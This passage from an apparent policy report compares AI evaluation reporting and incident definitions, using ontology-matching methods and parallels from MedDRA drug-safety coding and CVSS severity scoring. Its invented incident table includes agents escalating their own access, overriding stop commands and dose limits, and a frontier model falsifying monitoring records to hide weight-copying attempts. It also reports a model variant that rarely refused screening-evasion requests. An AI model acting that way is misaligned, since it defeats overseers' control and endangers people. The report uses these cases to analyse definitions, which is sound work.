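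The evidence is therefore strong for the second way of qualifying as Critical, planning and carrying out a whole attack, and weaker for the first, which requires exploits in many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more relevant to the first, because Irregular, an outside evaluator, had models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" and 39% of the "Hard", but solved none of the "Elite" ones. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels don't match how difficult the model found the challenges. Since a model needs to qualify in only one way, OpenAI's rating looks well founded, and "support" fairly describes what the institute's test adds.

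Later accounts could easily turn "support" into "confirm", or omit that the safeguards were off. The headline of Constantin's article already omits that "five hours" was the fastest of the 12 runs. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The article gives both figures, and the longer one is still alarming, but a hospital planning how quickly its staff must notice an intrusion would want to know how much the times vary.

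Variants of a model can also behave differently under the same name. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biology tests on several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. On a set of requests about evading screening, an early variant without the outer filters rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. All of these were called "GPT-6.2 Astra", so someone who recorded only that name could accurately write either that the model nearly always refused or that it rarely did.

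The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test models from other laboratories. If the institute uses the same network under the same conditions, readers could compare developers without translating their risk levels. Even if every new model broke in, readers could still compare how long each took and how much it cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run, for example, cost $429, more than twice as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

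### What Evaluation Cards would repair

Reuel and colleagues built a website that adds four signals to published test scores. They designed the signals around questions that came up repeatedly in their interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

| Signal | What it shows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Which basic settings are missing | Leaves out hardware and sources of randomness |
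| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about a benchmark contain information | Measures how much is there, not how good it is |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and known risks of the benchmark | Relies on reporters to describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or reporters differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed | Needs at least two reports, and ignores chance |

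The comparability signal would help most with the ARC-AGI-3 scores. If the collection held both scores, the 29.7-point gap between them would trigger a warning, and readers would learn that the setups differed. The website's summary mode gives such warnings in plain language for officials and other non-specialists, and its research mode lists the settings. Both modes draw on the same record, so a hospital's officer and its engineers could read different versions and still connect them.

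The 5% threshold is crude because it is the same however many questions a test has. Suppose two testers each draw 200 questions from the same large pool, and the model can answer 80% of the pool. Chance alone would make their scores differ by at least five points about one time in five. With 10,000 questions each, a gap of that size would almost certainly mean that the tests differed in some way. A threshold that depended on the number of questions would produce fewer false alarms on small tests and catch smaller real differences on large ones.

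The signals are less useful for the other examples. A record of the scoring rule would show that the hallucination rate is a particular metric, but readers would still need its formula. Risk levels are not test scores, so none of the four signals would explain what "Critical" means or whether it accounts for safeguards.

Outsiders can fill some gaps without developers' help by matching names, tracing scores to their sources and rerunning public tests. Only the developer can fill others, because it knows which settings it used, which variant it tested and how many unfavourable runs it left out. It also decides who may test a model with the safeguards off. The AI Security Institute and SecureBio could test the model separately from its safeguards because OpenAI gave them that access.

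Mamirov and colleagues explain that developers hold back information because documenting it takes staff time, and because details about training data or methods could help competitors. They propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every major developer would publish in a format that software can read. Reuel and colleagues are more doubtful about forms, because people have often failed to fill them in. They prefer to collect the information that already exists and show what is missing. The two approaches complement each other, because showing what is missing gives developers a reason to fill in the form, but only if customers care about the gaps.

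Developers can fairly withhold training methods for commercial secrecy and the details of a successful cyberattack for safety. Neither reason applies strongly to a test's temperature, length limit and number of runs, or to whether the safeguards were on. These details take a few lines to state and reveal little. A hospital could ask for them in its purchase contract, along with the right to be told about later corrections to the card.

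## Matching vocabularies by formal methods

The 100 model cards that Mamirov and colleagues examined had 947 different section names. Checking each name against every other would take 447,931 comparisons, too many for a person but easy for a program. Computer scientists have tested such programs against one another since 2004, mostly on medical and scientific vocabularies.

In *Ontology Matching*, Euzenat and Shvaiko (2013) define *matching* as the process of finding relationships between the terms of different ontologies. Its output is an *alignment*, a set of *correspondences* between terms. Not all researchers use these words the same way. For example, *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" for the process.

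Writing an ontology doesn't remove the need for matching. Euzenat and Shvaiko point out that different parties will generally adopt different ontologies, so using ontologies only moves the problem to a higher level. If a developer and a regulator each publish an ontology, somebody still has to work out how the two correspond.

### Matching two incident databases

Agarwal and Nene's side-by-side list of the fields in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC provides a small, real example. A matcher (a program that finds correspondences) first looks for fields with similar wording. It would correctly pair "Title" with "Headline/title", but it might also wrongly pair "Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties" with "Harm(s)", because the first field names victims and the second lists kinds of harm. It would find no similarly worded match for the AI Incident Database's "Date", because AIAAIC uses "Released"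 and "Occurred".

A matcher can use the structure of the harm fields to work out what they record. AIAAIC divides "Harm(s)" into groups such as environmental and financial harms, so it can't be a list of victims. For the date fields, a matcher could compare examples, because some of the AI Incident Database's entries came from AIAAIC and have a record in each database. If "Date" usually agreed with "Occurred" in those records, the two fields would probably mean the same thing.

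The matcher then assigns a relation to each pair of terms. The two may be equivalent, one may be broader than the other, or they may overlap. For example, the AI Incident Database has a field for the "alleged deployer", while AIAAIC has one for the "deployer". If AIAAIC enters only companies whose role is certain, its field is narrower. A program that treated the two fields as equivalent would drop the word "alleged" whenever it copied a record into AIAAIC's format.

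Each correspondence also gets a confidence value, usually between 0 and 1. Lushnei and colleagues write a correspondence as ⟨e₁, e₂, r, c⟩, which lists the two terms, the relation between them and the confidence. The correspondence between the date terms might be written ⟨Date, Occurred, ≡, 0.8⟩, where ≡ means "equivalent".

That 0.8 is the matcher's own score, and it doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of such pairs are right. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly comparison of matchers. In a test on terms from recycling and manufacturing, every pair that the matcher Matcha gave its highest confidence score was wrong. Discarding pairs below 0.9 still cut its wrong answers from 222 to 46 without losing a correct one, but the organisers needed the right answers to choose that cut-off.

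The last step is a check for contradictions. Suppose a matcher equates the AI Incident Database's "incident" with the OECD's because the word is the same, and also equates "near harm event" with the OECD's "near miss". The database counts near harm events as incidents, so OECD near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards, would become incidents too. A program would report a contradiction only if the OECD's ontology stated that no event can be both an incident and a hazard. Somebody would then have to remove one of the correspondences.

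### Precision, recall and F-measure

Testers score an alignment against a *reference alignment*, a list of correspondences that they treat as correct. They use three measures:

- precision = correct pairs proposed / all pairs proposed
- recall = correct pairs proposed / all pairs in the reference
- F-measure = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a matcher proposes 50 pairs, the reference has 40, and 30 appear in both, precision is 30/50 = 0.60 and recall is 30/40 = 0.75. The F-measure is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. It is low if either precision or recall is low. If a matcher proposed only one pair, and that pair was correct, its precision would be perfect, but its recall would be 1/40 and its F-measure about 0.05.

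These measures can be unfair. Euzenat explains in *Semantic Precision and Recall for Ontology Alignment Evaluation* that a fully correct alignment can have low precision. Suppose the reference alignment lists term A as narrower than B, and B as equivalent to C. Then A is also narrower than C, but a matcher that proposed this would lose precision because the reference doesn't include that pair.

### Five relations for linking terms

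The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published the *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (2009), a common format for linking vocabularies. It has five relations for linking concepts in different vocabularies (quoted in DeBellis, 2023, a question to a W3C mailing list).

| SKOS relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| exactMatch | Interchangeable in a wide range of searches | "Artificial intelligence" and the federal "Super Intelligence", while they share a definition |
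| closeMatch | Interchangeable in some searches | "Critical safety incident" in California and in Illinois |
| broadMatch | The second term is broader | EU "serious incident" to OECD "AI incident" |
| narrowMatch | The second term is narrower | OECD "AI incident" to EU "serious incident" |
| relatedMatch | The terms are associated, but neither is broader | "Control incident" and "prompt injection" |

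The choice between an exact and a close match affects what a program does with the records. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* gives the example of a program that may merge two entries if they are an exact match but not if they are a close one. Carelessly labelling a match "exact" could therefore combine two regulators' files, which might be difficult to separate again.

Exact matches are also transitive, according to the definition reproduced by TDWG, a group that sets standards for biodiversity data. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, a program can infer that A exactly matches C, so one wrong match can produce others. In a draft of the standard, the W3C ruled out calling the same two terms both an exact match and a broader or related match, which lets software catch some mistakes.

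SKOS has no relation that means "overlapping". Anyone matching two overlapping terms has to choose between closeMatch, which suggests too much similarity, and relatedMatch, which leaves open whether the terms share any cases. This is a serious gap for incident definitions, because most of them overlap.

### How well matching programs perform

The 2025 evaluation had 12 tracks and 20 participating systems. Five of the tracks give a fair idea of the range:

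| Track | What the systems matched | Best F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Mouse and human body parts | 0.94 |
| Conference | Seven ontologies about organising conferences | 0.65 |
| Digital humanities | SKOS vocabularies from archaeology, history and computing | 0.64 (average) |
| Multilingual archaeology | Two vocabularies, in English, French, German and Italian | 0.33 (average) |
| Beyond equivalence | Product catalogues and other lists, with several relations | 0.19 (average) |

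The anatomy score is high largely because anatomists mostly call a body part by the same name in both species. A simple program that paired only identical names scored 0.77. Matcha produced the best anatomy alignment, but it failed the check for contradictions, which only four of 11 systems passed.

Conference terms are a better guide to incident terms because they are everyday words that each conference organiser defines slightly differently. For one version of the conference-matching test, the test's organisers asked a group of people whether they accepted each proposed match between terms, and recorded the share who did. Lawyers could do the same for incident definitions, which would show readers where they disagreed.

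The low scores in the last row come from a track that, according to OAEI's *BeyondEquivalence* (2025), tests five relations: equivalent, broader, narrower, overlapping and disjoint (having nothing in common). Two product catalogues in the track had 329 equivalent pairs and 55,573 overlapping ones, and the best system's F-measure on them was 0.002. The scores are low partly because matchers have mostly been designed to find equivalents, but matching incident definitions requires finding the other relations too.

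Human checking may not improve results if the checkers make mistakes. On the anatomy data, a matcher called ALIN scored 0.913 alone and 0.932 with answers from a simulated expert who was always right. With an expert who was wrong 10% of the time, it scored 0.909, slightly worse than with no help. Another matcher, LogMap, still benefited at that error rate.

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude that existing methods have plateaued. The next round of tests was due to finish on 30 September 2026 (OAEI, 2026).

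### Language models as matchers

Lushnei and colleagues used language models as the expert. LogMap did most of the matching, and only the uncertain pairs went to the model. For each pair, they gave the model both terms with their parent categories and, in some versions, their synonyms, and asked whether the terms meant the same thing.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the true pairs and rejected 73% of the false ones, averaged over nine biomedical tasks. On most tasks it helped about as much as a simulated expert with a 20% error rate. The average F-measure of the whole alignment rose only from 0.737 to 0.749, because LogMap had already assigned high confidence to most pairs. Precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851 while recall fell slightly, so the model was mainly useful for removing incorrect matches. The experiments cost less than $50 in total.

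The models might have memorised the answers, since the reference alignments are public. To check, the researchers asked a model about one dataset using only the terms' identification codes. It did hardly better than chance, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results on that dataset.

Deciding whether two terms are equivalent is easier than finding the right broader term. *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that had to do both without being told which was needed. The system used GPT-4.1-mini to look for an equivalent first and, if it found none, to search upwards through the other vocabulary for the closest broader term.

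| Subject (vocabularies) | Correct when an equivalent existed | Correct when only a broader term existed |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts (SNOMED, FMA) | 96% | 35% |
| Drugs (SNOMED, NCIT) | 98% | 38% |
| Diseases (NCIT, DOID) | 94% | 51% |
| Food (HeLiS, FoodOn) | 75% | 17% |

The right-hand column probably understates how often the answers were usable. The researchers created those cases by deleting the equivalent term and counting only its direct parent as correct. A system that chose the grandparent would have scored nothing, even though the grandparent is also a broader term.

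A bigger problem for legal terms is that AgentMap has no option for "overlapping". If its search fails, its final instruction is to choose the best available broader term, even if none fits perfectly. It would therefore label two definitions that merely overlap as equivalent or nested. Both studies used small models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better, but even a perfect model couldn't report an overlap without that option.

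### From body parts to legal definitions

None of the 2025 OAEI tracks tested legal definitions or AI incident terms. The closest is probably a 2026 track on ten defence, intelligence and security ontologies, with expert-checked reference alignments (OAEI, 2026). One of its tasks lets a system answer that no match exists, which would also help with incident terms.

The results should carry over fairly well to long lists of short labels, such as the section names on model cards, where a person could review the doubtful pairs. They carry over poorly to definitions such as California's, where the label conveys little of the meaning and the outcome depends on conditions like "outside of an evaluation". There are also few such definitions. Four terms make only six pairs, which a lawyer can compare without a program built for tens of thousands.

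Language is another obstacle. EU law has 24 official language versions. In matching French archaeology terms to Italian ones, the average score across all systems was 0.04. Current language models translate far better than most of those systems did, but even a good translation may not preserve a legal threshold.

### Vocabularies for AI risk

Researchers have already built machine-readable vocabularies for AI risk, and organisations could match their terms to one of these instead of to each other's. Ten organisations would then need ten alignments, rather than one for each of the 45 pairs.

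| Vocabulary | What it can express | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| AIRO (AI Risk Ontology, 2022) | An AI system's purpose, field of use, deployer and affected people, and the steps from a source of risk to its impact | Researchers who document AI risks or check whether EU law treats a system as high-risk |
| VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks, 2023) | Lists of values for AIRO's categories, such as kinds of purpose, risk source and impact | Mostly the same researchers |
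| AI extension of the Data Privacy Vocabulary | AI techniques, capabilities, risks and safeguards, next to terms for personal data and its legal use | People who build privacy and compliance tools |
| AI Cards (2024) | A summary of a system and its risks for people, with a version that software can read | A research proposal that builds on AIRO |

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis created AIRO from the draft EU AI Act and international risk management standards. A W3C community group maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which has a separate extension for the Act's terms. None of the reporting laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires companies to use any of the four.

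AIRO could preserve some of what the records lost in the invented case of the supplier's accounts. An AIRO record would list the missing confirmation step as the risk source, the 14 changed entries as the consequence, the clerk's lost afternoon as the impact, and turning the step back on as a control. A hospital that received this record would see at once that its own setup differs from the test.

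AIRO describes risks, which are events that may happen, but an incident record describes an event that has happened. Sidhu and colleagues list this mismatch among their open problems and ask whether people can adapt risk vocabularies to classify incidents. Adapting them would at least require adding the date, the number of runs and the evidence for each stated cause.

### Six events under four definitions

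The table compares the OECD's "AI incident", the EU's "serious incident", California's "critical safety incident" and the federal "control incident" by showing which of six invented events fit each definition. It does not account for where each event happened or who would have to report it.

| Event | OECD | EU | California | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A small AI model reads a scan as clear, and the patient dies of an untreated tumour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
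| B. A thief copies a frontier model's weights and uses the copy to steer a drone, which sprains a guard's wrist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C. An agent limited to one test folder gives itself access to the whole test server, with no harm | No | No | No | Yes |
| D. In everyday use at its developer, a frontier model falsifies monitoring records to hide attempts to copy its own weights, and staff stop it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
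| E. A frontier agent running a warehouse robot overrides a stop command, and the robot bruises a worker | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| F. A frontier agent running hospital drug pumps overrides a dose limit, and a patient dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers rest on assumptions. Event C counts only if the action was "significant", and event D meets California's definition only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Event B is not a control incident because a person directed the model.

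Comparing the columns gives a relation for each pair of terms:

| Pair | Events in both | Only in the first | Only in the second | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and OECD | A, F | None | B, E | EU nests inside OECD |
| OECD and California | B, E, F | A | D | Overlap |
| OECD and federal | E, F | A, B | C, D | Overlap |
| EU and California | F | A | B, D, E | Overlap |
| EU and federal | F | A | C, D, E | Overlap |
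| California and federal | D, E, F | B | C | Overlap |

Only one of the six pairs nests. Examples can only disprove nesting, so the definitions need checking too. Under these definitions, each of the EU's four kinds of harm has a counterpart in the OECD's list with the same or a lower threshold. The nesting is less certain for reports under the EU's Code of Practice, which also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, because a breach that harmed nobody might not be an OECD incident.

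A small set of examples can easily mislead. Without Event B, every example that meets California's definition would also be a control incident, and a matcher that relied on examples would wrongly place California's term entirely within the federal one.

### The cost of translating one term as another

Suppose a clerk replaces one term with another on every event recorded under it. Precision is the share of relabelled events that meet the new term's definition. Recall is the share of all events meeting that definition that the clerk relabelled.

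| Translation | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident as OECD incident | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| OECD incident as EU serious incident | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| OECD incident as California's term | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| California's term as control incident | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EU serious incident as control incident | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.33 |

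Every EU serious incident is also an OECD incident, so an official can safely add EU serious incidents to a list of OECD incidents, though the list will be incomplete. If the official added OECD incidents to a list of EU serious incidents, half of the added entries would be wrong. The F-measure is the same in both directions, so it does not show this difference.

The F-measure also ranks the pairs in a misleading order, so the relation between two terms is more useful to a regulator than their score. Both pairs that score 0.75 only overlap, so any event relabelled from one term to the other, in either direction, needs checking. The EU and OECD terms score lower, but relabelling events in one direction is always correct.

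These fractions would be very different for real events, because the six examples were chosen to test the edges of each definition. If a developer logged 200 control incidents in a year and only one met California's definition, translating every entry as a "critical safety incident" would mislabel 199 of them. A table like this helps identify how two terms differ, but measuring how often the difference matters requires a sample of real records.

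### How close matches drift apart

The terms at the two ends of the chain EU, OECD, California, federal match poorly, even though each neighbouring pair might be called a "close match" on a quick reading. The neighbouring pairs have F-measures of 0.67, 0.75 and 0.75, while the two end terms, "serious incident" and "control incident", have an F-measure of only 0.33 and share a single event.

For example, a clerk correctly relabels the misread scan (event A) from an EU serious incident to an OECD incident. A second clerk, relying on the next close match, relabels it as a critical safety incident, and a third relabels it as a control incident. The final file records that an agent exceeded its limits, although no agent was involved.

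In a longer chain, the first and last organisations can use the same word for entirely different events. Suppose one organisation uses "incident" for events 1 to 10, the next for events 3 to 12, the next for events 5 to 14, and so on. Each shares eight of its ten events with the next. The sixth organisation uses the word for events 11 to 20, none of which the first counts as incidents.

The W3C defines *skos:closeMatch* as not transitive, to avoid "compound errors" across more than two vocabularies. A program that follows the standard will not infer that the first and last terms in a chain of matches also match each other, but a person or a badly written program still can. It is safer to reclassify the original record under the final definition, which is possible only if the facts were passed on with the label.

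### Disputes and revisions

An alignment can record that the OECD requires harm for an incident and that the US agencies do not. It can't show which rule is better or resolve a dispute about a single event. In event E, somebody has to judge whether one ignored stop command means that the developer "lost control" of the model, and two officials who accept the same alignment could still disagree about that.

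Alignments also go out of date. The first draft of the EU AI Act called an organisation that uses an AI system a "user", and the final Act calls it a "deployer". An alignment that used the old word would have needed relabelling even where the meaning stayed the same. The exact match between "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" will need changing if Congress narrows the newer term.

A revision can also break a correspondence between two terms even if their labels stay the same. Suppose the EU extended "serious incident" to near misses, as GovAI recommends for mandatory reporting in general. Event D could then become an EU serious incident, since staff stopped the model before it caused harm, but it would still not be an OECD incident. The only nested pair among the four terms would become another overlapping pair. A program using the old alignment would keep adding every EU report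 to the OECD total. If each correspondence named the version of both definitions, the program could at least stop and flag the correspondence for review when either definition changed.

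## Shared vocabularies in drug safety and software security

An alignment links vocabularies that different organisations built separately. In the 1990s, drug companies and medicines regulators avoided much of the work of making alignments by agreeing to describe side effects with one dictionary. Software companies and security researchers use the same number to identify each security flaw, even when they disagree about how bad the flaw is. Both systems have been in use for more than two decades, long enough for researchers to measure how consistently people apply them.

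### MedDRA's five levels

The dictionary is the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). Companies previously used several dictionaries and often customised one for a single trial, according to *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012). MedDRA's present maintainer first released it in March 1999, according to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025). European, Japanese and US regulators then adopted it as a standard.

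The table follows one liver condition through the five levels. The example comes from *Hepatobiliary adverse drug reactions during treatment with olaparib*, and the counts, for version 26.1, come from *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population*.

| Level | Number of terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | 27 | Hepatobiliary disorders |
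| High-level group term | 354 | Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders |
| High-level term | 1,855 | Cholestasis and jaundice |
| Preferred term | 26,180 | Hepatitis cholestatic |
| Lowest-level term | 87,592 | Acute cholestatic hepatitis |

Coders, who turn reports into standard terms, choose from the lowest level, which includes synonyms and everyday phrases. Each term at this level belongs to one preferred term, which represents a single medical concept. A preferred term can belong to several organ classes, as influenza does to both infections and respiratory disorders. Only one class is primary, so standard tables count the preferred term once.

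New versions of MedDRA come out every March and September. Users can request changes, which medical officers review. For the March 2026 version, they processed 1,380 requests and approved 1,042, according to the trade newsletter RegIntelHub. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) asks companies and authorities to coordinate the date they switch versions. Otherwise, one might send a term the other's software doesn't recognise.

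The maintainer can also update the vocabulary between scheduled releases. The version of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, and an extra release on 19 April added 68. Some national authorities were slow to adopt them, so for a while two countries could have coded the same illness differently.

### From a patient's words to a signal

Suppose a patient on a new blood pressure drug complains of "trouble falling asleep", and a doctor reports it in those words, which are called the *verbatim term*. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) explains that a coder would probably assign it to the preferred term "Initial insomnia". If another doctor wrote only "insomnia" about a similar patient, the coder would choose "Insomnia". Companies must code only the reported words, without interpreting them or drawing on other sources,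 according to Sharma's training slides, *Introduction to MedDRA* (2021).

The coded report then enters a database, where analysts look for *signals*, which are side effects reported unusually often for one drug. They start with four counts:

| | Reports of the side effect | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| Other drugs | c | d |

One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

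PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Analysts also calculate chi-square, which measures how far the counts are from what they would expect if the drug made no difference. With N as the total number of reports:

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

*A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system events* defines a signal as a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) above 2 and a chi-square above 4. *Is Omalizumab Related to Ear and Labyrinth Disorders* also requires at least three reports.

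Suppose the database has 400 reports about the blood pressure drug and 20,000 about other drugs. Each of three sleep terms appears in four of the drug's reports and 80 of the others, and no report contains more than one of these terms.

| Term | The drug | Other drugs | PRR | Chi-square | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial insomnia | 4 of 400 | 80 of 20,000 | 2.5 | 3.4 | No |
| Insomnia | 4 of 400 | 80 of 20,000 | 2.5 | 3.4 | No |
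| Middle insomnia | 4 of 400 | 80 of 20,000 | 2.5 | 3.4 | No |
| All three together | 12 of 400 | 240 of 20,000 | 2.5 | 10.4 | Yes |

A program that checked one term at a time would find nothing, even though every coder chose an accurate term. A signal from the combined terms would show that insomnia makes up a larger share of this drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. It would not prove that the drug disturbs sleep, because patients or doctors may have had some other reason to report insomnia.

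### Signals hidden between terms

Searching at a higher level does not always solve the problem. "Lethargy", "Listless" and "Fatigue" belong to three different organ classes, so no higher-level term groups any of them together. The high-level term that contains "Abdominal discomfort" also contains "Hiccups" and "Breath odour", and reports of these could obscure a signal about pain.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore built 104 groups of its own, drawing on the judgement of more than 80 reviewers. Most have a narrow list of terms that almost certainly indicate the condition and a broad list of terms that merely suggest it. Proestel and colleagues tested the groups on 459 trials. For 93% of the narrow lists, the condition was more common among people taking drugs already known to cause it than among people not taking them. This is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass,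 since many groups would show such a difference by chance alone.

Grouping terms creates another vocabulary to maintain. CIOMS (2022), an international council of medical organisations, observes that several organisations had independently built their own groups of MedDRA terms. The FDA's groups mix terms from several versions, including obsolete ones, and had to be cleaned before they could be used in *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025). Grouping can reveal more signals, but *How to interact with medical terminologies* reports that it does not necessarily reveal them sooner.

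Real reports can be as scattered across terms as the invented ones. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* examined the terms in a standard search for a group of lung diseases. Terms that explicitly named such a disease made up 34.5% to 41.8% of the total, depending on the drug. The rest included vaguer terms such as "pulmonary toxicity". Some of those reports may concern other lung problems, but an analyst who searched only for the explicit terms would miss them all.

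Deciding which events to count, before any are coded, can also change the totals. Trials usually count only events that began or worsened after treatment started. Schroll and colleagues cite a study that found at least 26 ways to apply this rule, and these gave counts of two to seven events on the same test data.

### How often coders disagree

Three studies give very different impressions of how reliable the coding is:

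| Source | What the coders did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A study reviewed by Schroll and colleagues | Two people independently coded 260 events from a trial | They chose different preferred terms for 12% |
| Brajovic, Blaser and colleagues (2018), in *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* | An FDA expert checked 3,234 codes assigned by PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients share their experiences | The expert accepted 97% |
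| Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA* | 26 Norwegian coders each coded 11 ambiguous reports | 36% of answers fully matched the agreed standard |

The tasks explain much of the difference. The FDA expert only had to judge whether an existing code was acceptable, which is easier than arriving at the same code independently. The Norwegian reports were deliberately ambiguous, and most needed several terms, all of which had to match. The 12% figure is probably closest to everyday work, but it comes from two people using MedDRA for the first time. Higher in the hierarchy, their disagreement fell to about 5%, so many of the terms they disagreed on were related.

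In Norway, coders most often replaced one term with another (30% of answers). In 18% they left something out, and in 6% they added an unnecessary term. The coders' difficulty ratings did not match where they made mistakes, so asking them to flag hard cases would miss many errors. However, the study with two coders found more errors in the cases they called difficult.

One patient wrote to PatientsLikeMe about "stumbling, falling and tripping", slow thinking and a failing memory. The site's staff coded this as memory disturbance, slowed thinking and muscular incoordination. An FDA expert pointed out that they had left out the falls, which matter for safety. Many of the other differences between the site's coding and the FDA's arose because the staff often chose general terms so that patients with similar problems could find one another, while the FDA wanted the most specific term available.

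### Keeping the original words

The most serious coding failure in this literature occurred in Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The first publication called the drug "generally well tolerated", although "emotional lability" was more common in the paroxetine group. The FDA and independent experts found that this term referred only to patients with suicidal tendencies. Other cases of suicidal tendencies were recorded as aggression or worsening depression. Schroll and colleagues judge that the miscoding seemed deliberately misleading.

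*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that, years later, researchers obtained the original case forms for 34% of the 275 participants and reclassified events they considered miscoded. They could not have learned what "emotional lability" stood for from the published table alone. They concluded that the trial had shown neither safety nor efficacy.

Rules that stop coders from guessing at motives can also hide events. A 2011 coding manual told coders to enter "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration unless the report stated that the purpose was suicide. A search for suicide attempts would miss a report coded this way. In a later trial, *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled study of vortioxetine on cognitive function*, researchers searched the investigators' original wording for possible suicide-related events.

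Even the patient's original words are sometimes not enough to judge a code. A PatientsLikeMe user entered "Shocked by electricity house", which staff coded as seizures. The staff had asked the patient, who was describing seizures. The code looks absurd without that correspondence, and the FDA expert, who did not have it, could not assess the code.

### Naming, classing and scoring a software flaw

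Software security specialists divide the description of a flaw among three systems. A website might let a visitor post a comment containing hidden code, which then runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. Specialists call this stored cross-site scripting. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) used a real flaw of this type in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*.

| Question | System | Answer |
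|---|---|---|
| Which flaw is it? | CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | CVE-2020-13145 |
| What type of flaw is it? | CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | CWE-79, cross-site scripting |
| How severe is it? | CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | A score from 0 to 10 |

An evaluator produces a CVSS base score by answering eight questions, such as where the attacker has to be, whether the victim has to do anything, and how far the attack exposes data. A formula turns the answers into a number, and 9.0 or above is "Critical". This label rates a single flaw, whereas OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a model can do.

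FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, stresses that the score measures severity, not risk. A severe flaw on a computer that holds nothing valuable may pose little risk. Yet 56% of the CVSS users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed included the score in their risk assessments.

### How consistently people score severity

Wunder and colleagues recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each person scored four of eight flaws from short written descriptions. The researchers focused on three of the eight CVSS questions, which experienced evaluators had said often caused arguments.

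Fifty-eight percent of respondents said that the stored cross-site scripting flaw requires the victim to take part. This is correct according to the official examples, because the victim has to visit the page. Many of the others reasoned that opening a page does not count. Respondents split roughly 60 to 40 on "scope", meaning whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, for every flaw tested. Agreement on scope was between 0.04 and 0.08 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, as with Cohen's kappa.

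Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again:

| Flaw | Same severity level | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Web server discloses its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Malicious document in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a browser cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Of these people, 68% changed the severity level they gave to at least one flaw, and 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed. Ratings rose about as often as they fell, so people had not generally become stricter or more lenient.

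These figures probably overstate the inconsistency of published scores. The researchers chose flaws and questions likely to cause disagreement, and two of the four repeated items were weaknesses that some participants thought nobody should score with CVSS. Participants also worked alone, whereas 55% said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work. But a formula can make a judgement look more objective than it is. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily because it produced the low score that seemed right.

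Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful. This may be partly because the rest of a record is still usable when its score is disputed. If one company rates CVE-2020-13145 a 4 and another rates it an 8, they still know they are discussing the same flaw and can check whether both have fixed it.

### What keeps the shared terms in use

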